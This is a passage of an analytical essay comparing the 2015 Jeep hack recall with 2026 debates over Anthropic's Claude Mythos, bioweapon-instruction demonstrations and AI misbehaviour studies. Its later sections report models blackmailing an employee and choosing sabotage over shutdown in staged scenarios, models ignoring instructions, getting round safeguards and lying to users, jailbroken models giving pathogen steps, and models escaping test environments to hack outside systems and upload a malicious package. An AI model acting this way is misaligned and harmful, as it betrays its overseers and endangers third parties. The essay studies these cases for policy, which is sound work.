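GAO reports that staff at NHTSA's laboratory in Ohio tested the repair by recreating the Jeep demonstration, and found that Fiat Chrysler's first measures had failed and that the company needed to do more. Nobody seems to have done a similar independent evaluation for GM in 2011. In September NHTSA (2015) also demanded Fiat Chrysler's security tests and design standards, with penalties of up to $7,000 a day for failing to answer.

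NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the inquiry that January, concluded that the repairs appeared to have removed the danger. Based on figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), about 38% of the recalled vehicles had been through the recall by October 2015, and nearly 99% by July 2017. Because a recall depends on owners acting, most of these cars went months without the new software. In the meantime, Sprint's block protected them from attacks over its network without owners having to do anything.

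### Rival explanations of the response

Miller told Scientific American that remote access was "the big difference" from the pair's earlier work (*Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*). It is probably the main reason the Jeep hack led to a recall and the Ford and Toyota hacks did not. But it can't explain why GM avoided a recall, since researchers had also controlled GM's cars remotely, and NHTSA had known about it since 2010.

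When GAO asked NHTSA why it had treated the two cases differently, officials said they could not confirm the reason because of staff changes since 2011. They noted that Miller and Valasek planned to publish more detail than the researchers in the GM case had, which might let less skilled people repeat the attack. The officials gave this explanation four years later and were not sure of it, so it may not be why the agency acted differently. It is still a good reason, because publication would make a real attack more likely.

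Suppose that repairing 1.4 million vehicles costs $20 each, or $28 million, and that an attack on many of them at once would do $2.8 billion of harm. The weather forecasters' rule for deciding when to take a precaution would justify the repair if the chance of such an attack were above 1%. Publishing instructions for exploiting a flaw that only a handful of researchers knew about might raise the chance from below 1% to above it. If the carmaker expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, its threshold would be 10%. A regulator and a carmaker could therefore disagree about a recall even if they agreed on every fact about the Jeep.

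Publicity on its own had not led to a recall before. *The New York Times* covered the 2010 paper, and the same journalist was at the wheel in the 2013 and 2015 demonstrations, so a vivid story about an identifiable person was not new in 2015. In February 2015 the television programme "60 Minutes" showed researchers taking over a car through OnStar, and no recall followed, though by then GM had finished its repair or nearly so. Publicity may still have affected the timing in July. NHTSA had heard about the flaw from Fiat Chrysler on the 15th and received technical details on the 17th, but it asked for a recall only on the day the article came out. It had received the researchers' report the day before, so it is unclear from the dates whether the report or the article prompted the request.

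Naming the maker did not lead to a recall in 2013, but it probably mattered more when the attack was remote, because Jeep owners could see that their own cars were at risk. GM's customers could not complain about a flaw in an unnamed "moderately priced sedan".

Fiat Chrysler also had legal reasons to cooperate. According to Scientific American, the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, was already faulting the company over 23 earlier recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles. That would have made a 24th hard to refuse. Owners sued over the hacking in August, after the recall, so the lawsuit cannot have caused it, but the prospect of one might have contributed. Fear of liability would also explain why the company agreed to a safety recall while denying any safety defect.

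The best explanation for the speed of the recall is that a fix already existed. Fiat Chrysler had released its software update five days before NHTSA asked for a recall, whereas GM had no working fix in 2011. NHTSA could have pressed GM to warn owners or to switch OnStar off, but drivers relied on OnStar to summon ambulances. However, a fix does not by itself lead to a recall, as Fiat Chrysler had planned to distribute its update without one.

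Four demonstrations are too few to distinguish between five explanations, particularly when the last one had nearly all the favourable conditions. Most likely, remote access and the coming publication made the danger serious enough for NHTSA to act, the article and the company's bad record made refusing damaging for the company, and the finished software let it comply within two days. If so, the researchers could not have got a quick recall from GM in 2011 just by putting a journalist in the Impala, though they might have got the repair sooner.

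### Whether the highway was necessary

Greenberg had agreed to lose control of the car without the consent of the drivers around him. In *Wired Jeep hack*, Hackett (2015) urged readers not to let "stunt storytelling" eclipse the message about the flaw. The university team had set a safer precedent by taking over only its own test cars, in secured places, and nobody disputed its results on those grounds.

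There is little sign that the added danger of using a public highway made other drivers any safer, since Fiat Chrysler had already released its fix. A test track would have left carmakers one more difference from ordinary driving to point to, but their actual objection was that earlier attacks had needed a cable. A Jeep on a closed track with only the driver inside would have answered that equally well. NHTSA's stated reasons for wanting a recall were the risk of a crash and the planned publication, and neither depended on where Greenberg was driving. The highway may have brought the article more readers.

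The article also produced some false alarms. NHTSA reviewed 30 reports from owners who thought hackers had or might have interfered with their vehicles, 26 of which arrived after the article appeared. Most concerned features such as the radio, navigation or air conditioning, and NHTSA could not confirm any hacking. The reports were few for 1.4 million vehicles, so the false alarms did little harm.

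### Private warnings and publication dates

The university team kept GM's name and some technical details out of its paper so that criminals could not copy the attack. Karl Koscher, one of the researchers, later told reporters that the team had not thought the industry was ready to produce a quick fix. After GM took almost five years to fix the flaw, he came to favour going public.

As late as 2016, GAO found no reports of remote attacks affecting safety outside research. Secrecy may have helped prevent them, but there would also have been no attacks if criminals had no interest in crashing cars. In that case, secrecy protected nobody and only let GM act slowly. The lack of attacks therefore does not show whether the private approach worked. It also does not show that GM was right to be slow, because the company could not have known in 2010 that it would have five years without such attacks.

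Miller and Valasek combined the two approaches by telling the company first, giving it months to prepare, and then publishing. The software industry had long worked this way, and GAO cites Microsoft as a company with a policy for receiving such reports. A fixed publication date puts pressure on the company without giving criminals the method on the first day, but it works badly when the repair takes longer than the researchers allow. If the university team had published full instructions in 2011 after a nine-month wait, GM would have had no working fix, and millions of drivers would have been exposed to anyone who could follow them. It would have been better to name GM and describe the danger while holding back the instructions. Developers of AI systems that find software flaws faced the same choice in 2026.

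American copyright law also restricted researchers' access to the software in cars. In 2015, regulators added an exemption for good-faith research. One industry association had opposed the change because it thought easier access would make cars harder to protect. Two leading researchers told GAO that the exemption would let more people look for flaws without fear of a lawsuit.

### Rules after the recall

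The recall left open what counts as a defect. NHTSA and Fiat Chrysler had reached opposite conclusions about the same flaw, and the agency started writing guidance on when a security weakness calls for a recall. In January 2016 it and 18 carmakers agreed on voluntary safety principles that included working with outside researchers. Carmakers had just opened a centre for sharing information about threats. NHTSA did not expect to decide before 2018 whether it needed binding standards, and half of the 32 companies and experts whom GAO interviewed doubted that fixed government standards could keep up with changing attacks. NHTSA had spent only $0.9 million on vehicle cybersecurity research in 2015.

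The binding rule was Regulation No. 155, which a UN vehicle standards forum adopted in 2020. Under it, a carmaker must show an approval authority, before it can sell a car, that it can find and manage security risks both during design and after sale. It must also watch for attacks and respond to them. The European Union applied the rule to new types of vehicle from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. By its own account, GM was not organised to deal with such flaws in 2010. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so the rule does not bind carmakers there.

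## Claude Mythos in 2026: one demonstration, opposite readings

The researchers who hacked into cars had to decide how much to publish about a few flaws. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic faced the same decision on a much larger scale. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software, many of them still unrepaired. Anthropic announced what the model could do but let only selected organisations use it. Within days the heads of America's largest banks were discussing the threat with the Treasury, while critics called the announcement marketing.

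The two sides were often answering different questions. Some people asked whether Mythos could do what Anthropic claimed. Others asked whether cheaper models could do the same, whether any of these models could beat a well-defended network, or whether Anthropic was using fear to sell its products. At least one prominent critic believed both that the model was dangerous and that the announcement was an advertisement.

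### What Anthropic announced on 7 April

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. An attacker has to do both, first spotting a mistake in the code that they could use and then building something that uses it, for example to crash a computer or take it over.

Anthropic reported that Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly always without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

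Anthropic restricted access because it expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models soon, and it wanted defenders to fix as much as possible first. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that Mythos had no special training in hacking and that its skill came from general improvements every leading AI company was pursuing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers worried most about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into a complete attack.

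Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic let 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use Mythos to search their own systems and important open-source software for security flaws. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised free use worth up to $100 million and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Outsiders could check only part of this. Anthropic published details of some flaws that the software's makers had already repaired. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. The hash committed Anthropic to a claim without giving the secret away. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text has not changed since April. But a hash proves only that the document existed. Until Anthropic released the details, outsiders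 could not tell whether a flaw was serious, or even real.

### Doubts about Anthropic's motives

David Sacks, who headed President Trump's council of technology advisers, said the world had to take the threat seriously, but that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics" (The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*). Sam Altman, head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, called the announcement fear-based marketing.

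Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, mocked Anthropic's "marketing schtick" at a conference that week, and compared it to announcing the atomic bomb in a comic strip. Yet he also told Platformer that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". He thought that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would match the leading models at finding flaws in about six months. Anyone who quoted only the joke would have mistaken him for a disbeliever. (He worked for a security company, so he had some interest in alarm himself.)

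Anthropic stood to gain from the attention, and it was rumoured that the company would soon sell shares to the public. These motives were a good reason to want independent tests, but they were poor evidence about what the tests would find, because a company can profit from a true warning as well as a false one. Anthropic also gave up some revenue by keeping the model off general sale, which is mild evidence that it meant what it said. The evidence is only mild because many customers might not have bought Mythos anyway. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that it could cost five times as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

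Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, made a more technical case in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that Anthropic had made the task easier by turning off sandboxing, a barrier that limits the damage a program can do after an attacker breaks into it. He also argued that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. In the first objection Marcus doubted that the result would transfer to real computers, while in the other two he accepted the result but denied that it was much of an advance.

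Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class, with guardrails, to paying customers. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus summed up the pattern as "scare, hype, release". He recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had called its text generator GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it, and that some of the people involved later joined Anthropic. This precedent is a fair reason to give less weight to Anthropic's claims.

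Marcus also pointed out that the world had not ended. That was much weaker evidence, because few people had access to the model and defenders were repairing flaws. Suppose a reader gave the warning a 50% chance of being right, and thought two quiet months were 90% likely if it was right and 99% likely if it was wrong. After two quiet months, Bayes' rule would lower the reader's confidence in the warning to about 48%.

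### AISLE's small models

Sceptics often cited an experiment by AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the company gave eight small, cheap models the pieces of code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, one of Anthropic's main examples, but only one fully worked out the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

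The small models had an easier task than Mythos, because AISLE had already picked out the right piece of code for them to check, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the small models received hints. Fort acknowledges that the experiment did not test whether they could find the flaws unaided.

A reader, Chase Brower, then noticed that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after programmers had fixed it. AISLE ran both versions past its models, three times each, and published the results for six of them. Those six models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Three of them reported one every time on both versions, so their answers could not show whether the flaw was there.

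If one piece of code in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model flags every real flaw but also two-thirds of the sound pieces, it will raise 667 alarms, only one of them genuine. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary code than on repaired code, which looks a lot like flawed code. But someone would still have to check the alarms, which is much of the work of finding a flaw.

Fort replies that a good system built around the model can filter out such errors. AISLE's own record supports this better than the experiment does. Outsiders had confirmed more than 180 flaws that its system had found in over 30 projects since mid-2025. This is good evidence that defenders did not have to wait for Mythos, because a company without access to it was already finding real flaws in well-maintained software. The record is weaker evidence about attacks. When AISLE prompted the small models for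 a way past an obstacle in the FreeBSD attack, none produced Mythos's solution. Several produced alternatives, which AISLE did not test.

According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the security writer Bruce Schneier, the author Cal Newport and Marcus all quoted AISLE's experiment. Because they relied on the same evidence, their agreement did not strengthen the argument.

### One flaw in curl

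Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Anthropic's partners offered him access to Mythos, but he never received it, and someone else eventually ran the model on curl for him. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the model listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team accepted one, of low severity, along with about twenty ordinary bugs. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools, and concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing".

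People who quoted this often left out the rest of the post. Stenberg also wrote that AI tools were far better at finding flaws than any older kind of software, and that projects which had not used them would probably find a huge number. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. His result therefore showed how little one Mythos scan added to curl, one of the few programs that similar tools had already searched.

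Later discoveries suggest that the earlier tools had still left flaws in curl for Mythos to find. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the June version of curl fixed 18 security flaws, six of them found by AISLE. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that another 22 were awaiting a fix in October, including the first of high severity since 2023. By late November, Stenberg had confirmed 81 for the year. Some may have been in new code, but one of those fixed in June was 25 years old, so the May scan had missed at least one existing flaw.

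The curl figures therefore support Stenberg's view that Mythos was nothing special, at least as someone used it that day. They also support Anthropic's broader warning that AI was making flaws much easier to find. In May curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, and their quality was higher than ever (Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*). Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them.

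One of his doubts held up. In November a newer Anthropic service reported 45 security flaws in curl. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, found that 41 of the reports identified real problems, but only five were security flaws, all of low severity. The team had recently become stricter about what counted as a security flaw. The same tendency to report ordinary bugs as security flaws may have inflated the counts of serious flaws from Glasswing. Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's testing for the project, called the severity of its partners' findings "estimated".

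### Tests by outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos in April. In one set of tests, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, and that no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

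AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for a later version of Mythos, supplied by Anthropic, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

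| Model | Took over the company network | Completed an attack on a simulated industrial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The gap between the two versions of Mythos on the company network could be luck. If the two were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much almost one time in five. The results for the industrial plant make it more likely that the newer version is better.

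A 30% success rate is useful to an attacker, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 83%. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's prices for Mythos. A human expert charging $200 an hour would cost $4,000 for the 20 hours. Mythos was therefore not clearly cheaper than an expert, but it would have let people attack networks without finding an expert willing to help them.

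AISI limited its claims about how Mythos would perform on real networks. The test networks were small and weakly defended, and the model started with access to them. Nobody tried to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, so the 83% figure applies only to unmonitored networks. The tests showed that Mythos could attack a neglected network, but not whether it could attack a well-guarded one.

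XBOW, a company that tests security by attacking its clients' systems, tried Mythos separately. The Decoder reports that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. Mythos did less well on questions of judgment, such as whether a command was safe to run. XBOW also found that a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often did as well as Mythos at a lower cost.

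*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 11 June 2026, then tried to settle the argument by combining public results from about 15 sets of tests, most of which measured how well models exploit flaws. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

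The study also explains why some people had thought the two models were equally capable. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and several tests were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher. Newer, harder tests showed a gap between them.

Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's advantage in finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing had paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found as many flaws with the same money. A fair comparison would give an older model the same budget on the same code. Epoch thought Mythos's main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered, which would save defenders a lot of work.

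Marcus's claim that Mythos was only incrementally better therefore did not hold up for exploiting flaws, but AISLE's and Stenberg's doubts about finding them held up. Marcus's objection about sandboxing partly held up. One of the harder tests left the usual protections on but did not require the model to escape the browser's sandbox. Doubts about guarded networks also remained reasonable, although Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

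Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, so if the trend continued, ordinary progress would bring other developers to the same level by about November. Neither side stressed this, though sceptics could fairly conclude that Mythos was no revolution, and a bank that it had until the autumn to prepare.

### The response in Washington

Anthropic briefed senior American officials before the announcement, including some at the government's cybersecurity agency and its centre for testing AI models. It offered to help them evaluate Mythos, but Platformer could not tell whether they would accept. Relations were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had tried to declare the company a supply-chain risk. A judge had blocked the designation while the case continued.

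By 10 April, three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell had met the heads of the biggest banks. No independent results were out yet, so they were acting mostly on the word of Anthropic and its partners.

This was sensible even for someone who thought the claims were probably exaggerated. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, though it admitted the figure was hard to estimate. If models like Mythos had a 10% chance of raising that cost by 10%, the expected extra loss was $5 billion a year. A meeting cost almost nothing, and even Glasswing's $104 million was about a fiftieth of that loss.

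The White House took longer to settle on a policy, and changed course more than once. On 21 May it pulled a planned order on AI. On 2 June President Trump signed one that set up a voluntary 30-day review. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a modest improvement on the preview, on 9 June. Three days later the government issued an export directive, which it lifted on 30 June. In September reporters were still describing divisions inside the White House.

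Doubt about what the model could do probably doesn't explain these changes. Sacks, the administration's best-known critic of Anthropic, had accepted in April that the threat was real. The evidence also grew stronger over the spring, as AISI reported better results for the later version and Epoch AI confirmed a large advance. By then The Decoder had reported that the government was itself testing Mythos.

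Officials could accept all of this and still disagree about what to do. A compulsory review would have caught careless developers but delayed the release of useful models. A voluntary review avoided the delay, but the developers who most needed checking could decline it. Export limits might keep a dangerous tool from hostile governments, but also from allies who wanted to repair their own software. The dispute with the Pentagon gave some officials another reason to distrust Anthropic, unrelated to hacking.

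One factual question did matter to the choice of remedy: how soon others would catch up. If Stamos was right that open-weight models were six months behind at finding flaws, restricting a single American model would give defenders a few months at most. That could be worthwhile if they used the time, but an official who expected them to waste it had good reason to oppose the restriction, even while believing everything Anthropic had said about the danger.

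### Whether the autumn attacks vindicated the warning

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

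Anthropic had predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread to people who would misuse them, and that attacks could become more frequent and more destructive. The reports support the prediction about frequency, and the timing fits Stamos's six-month estimate fairly well.

The autumn attacks offer less support for the more alarming part of the warning. The Centre said that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Anthropic mainly feared attackers who could find unknown flaws in well-made software and combine them into new attacks. The Centre's account gives little sign that this had become common. Criminals may have tried it unnoticed, but the autumn attacks are not evidence that they had.

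The attacks also don't show that Mythos itself was the danger. People with cheap open models could do considerable harm, which fits AISLE's view that the important abilities were already widespread. If so, keeping one model off the market could not have prevented most of the rise.

It is harder to tell whether Glasswing helped. Attackers cannot use a flaw that defenders have already repaired, so any attacks the project prevented go unrecorded. The rise in other attacks therefore does not show that the project failed, and Anthropic cannot treat a quiet summer as proof that it worked, since the summer might have been quiet anyway.

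The April sceptics were right about some things, such as Anthropic's interest in publicity and the strength of cheaper models, and the autumn did not change that. But they were wrong to treat these points as reasons to relax. AISI avoided that mistake in April, when it advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who could use their systems and keep thorough logs. This advice did not depend on whether Mythos was a breakthrough, and by the Centre's account it would have stopped most of what came in the autumn.

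## AI demonstrations staged for policymakers

AISI could test Mythos on simulated networks, where a successful attack harmed nobody. A model's instructions for making a biological weapon are harder to test, because the only conclusive test would be to follow them. Campaigners who want officials to worry about this danger therefore have to rely on evidence that falls short of proof. Researchers who think AI models might act against their users have a similar difficulty. They don't want to wait for a real case, so they invent a situation that might provoke the behavior.

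In both cases there is a gap between what the audience sees and what the demonstrator wants it to fear. Researchers have since tried to narrow the gap with laboratory trials of biological work and with records of how models misbehave in ordinary use.

### Weapon instructions on a laptop

In late 2025, Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, showed a reporter an app in which well-known AI models gave what looked like step-by-step instructions for making dangerous pathogens. According to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, CivAI had by then given about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees.

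One of CivAI's two claims was that people could get these models to ignore their safeguards. The audience could see this happen with the two models on the laptop, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though both were older than their companies' latest. Siddharth Hiregowdara, a CivAI co-founder, told TIME that senior staff at one congressional office were shocked, because a big AI company's lobbyists had assured them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented such behaviour. The staff were right to trust the lobbyists less after that, although the company's guardrails may have worked on its newer models.

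The second claim was that the instructions would help somebody make a weapon. Neither a congressional aide nor the reporter could judge that by looking at them. Google, which makes Gemini, said it could not verify the research without reviewing it. Hiregowdara said that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct", but officials had only CivAI's word for this. Anthropic's own trials had put Claude 3.5 Sonnet below its threshold for danger, but Anthropic had an interest in that result.

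CivAI could not test the instructions by making a pathogen, because that would have been dangerous and almost certainly illegal. It also could not publish them for biologists to check without giving them to anyone who wanted to use them. In 2023, the biologist Kevin Esvelt had gone about as far as a demonstrator can. After ChatGPT told him how to assemble a pathogen, he packed the unassembled pieces in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The box was more vivid than a demonstration on a laptop, but it also did not show that the pathogen could be assembled. Officials could best check the instructions by having government scientists with the right clearance read them in private.

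### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Researchers can also test the second claim by giving beginners a harmless version of the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial, which Active Site ran in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. The others had only the internet. Nobody taught either group laboratory technique, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

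Another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used models of the same generation but included only questions and programming tasks that people could do at a computer.

| | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Computer trial (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Time allowed | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
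| Main measure | Completing all three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of tasks |
| Internet only | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Baseline |
| Internet and AI | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 95% interval for the effect of AI | 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate | 2.63 to 6.87 times the accuracy |

In the computer trial, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets where the researchers could compare them. In the laboratory trial, AI made no clear difference to how many people finished. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two trials measured different things, so their results are not directly comparable, but they give some support to an official who accepted that CivAI's instructions were accurate and still doubted that a novice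 could carry them out.

The laboratory result is weaker than it looks, however, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

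The trial's conditions were also easier than those of real misuse in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a laboratory and supplies that a criminal would have to obtain, and they did not have to join the tasks into a complete project. But they could not study at home, and many may have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong. One of the trial's researchers, writing for the AI evaluator METR (2026), warns that such trials could underestimate what AI can do in real use and should not be the only basis for judging the risk.

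Many people explained the result by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing laboratory work and is hard to learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis from November 2026 by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found another cause. One core task began with a choice of materials that participants could work out entirely at a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them went on to succeed, or 21%. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had really used a combination and method that could work. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, so the hands-on part may have been about half as great an obstacle as it first seemed. (It may have been a greater obstacle than that suggests, because people who planned well may also have been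 better with their hands.)

The models in the trial had often given participants wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes, so repeating the trial with newer models might show a larger effect. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 SecureBio article by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, warns against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

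Doubt about CivAI's second claim was therefore reasonable when its staff toured Washington. The first good evidence, published in February 2026, mostly supported that doubt. By November, the same evidence had become a poor reason to relax because it covered models more than a year old.

### The blackmail experiments and the chimpanzees

Anthropic's best-known staged demonstration was about what models might choose to do. In 2025, its researchers had models act as the assistant at a fictional company and gave them a goal to pursue for it. The models learned from the company's emails that an employee who might block the goal was having an affair. Some then blackmailed the employee.

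According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), people with no technical background can follow CivAI's demonstrations of similar behaviour, which include models that choose sabotage over being shut down.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, makes the most thorough case against reading much into such scenarios. It points out that Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment showed that a model could produce blackmail, but gave little evidence of how readily it would do so elsewhere. Suppose a model blackmails the employee in 60 of 100 runs when it has no other way to reach its goal. It might do so in none if it could also write to the employee's manager. The 60% rate would then depend on the story at least as much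 as on the model.

Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Such anecdotes persuaded many researchers that apes could use language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found from the recordings that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange.

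AISI researchers argue that studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, repeat several of these mistakes. The studies often rely on striking examples, lack a control condition, and describe models as if they had wishes and beliefs. A menacing story can also make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between them without alarming anyone. When the conflict is between finishing a task and shutting down, the same wavering is taken as evidence that AI resists human control.

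The comparison is a fair criticism of method, but it does not show that the behaviour was unreal. Terrace's recordings undermined the claim that Nim was using language at all, whereas the models did write the blackmail messages. The objection that the result might not transfer to ordinary use is a good one because it rests on particular features of the story that could have changed the outcome. Researchers can test it by giving the model another option or removing the pressure. Summerfield and colleagues ask for better experiments because they think the danger may be serious.

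One reply is that models may also behave better in tests than in use if they recognise the test, so an artificial setting can hide bad behaviour as well as provoke it. This is a reason to distrust reassuring results too, but it does not make the blackmail scenario more realistic.

A stronger reply is to look for the behaviour outside experiments. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched more than 183,000 records of conversations with AI systems posted on the social network X. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which models, for example, ignored direct instructions, got round safeguards or lied to users. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold.

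This counters the claim that such behaviour happens only in fictional companies. It doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because people post conversations that surprise them, and the growth could partly reflect more people using AI agents. The count also includes conduct that was disobedient but not covert, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic cases. An official could reasonably conclude that models sometimes deceive people in ordinary work, without concluding that they would blackmail anyone.

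### Simulations connected to the internet

In the summer of 2026, several AI models caused or could have caused real damage during tests. CSET's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* article on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that broke out of test environments and tried to hack real systems. Anthropic described its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

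Critics of the blackmail experiments had compared a model to an actor, whose violence on stage does not predict how the actor behaves at home. The incidents make that comparison less reassuring, because an actor who fires a loaded gun, believing it to be a prop, can kill someone without wishing to. Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A model that is only playing a part can therefore cause harm if it mistakes a real setting for a staged one, and developers cannot assume that it will notice the mistake.

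The incidents gave officials who had dismissed the experiments because "it was only a simulation" good reason to think again, but they do not answer the rest of the objection. The models were doing the kind of thing their testers had asked them to do, in the wrong place, so the incidents are not evidence that models form hostile goals of their own or would choose to betray people unprompted. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and concealment is part of what makes scheming frightening. The incidents also do not measure how often models would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office.

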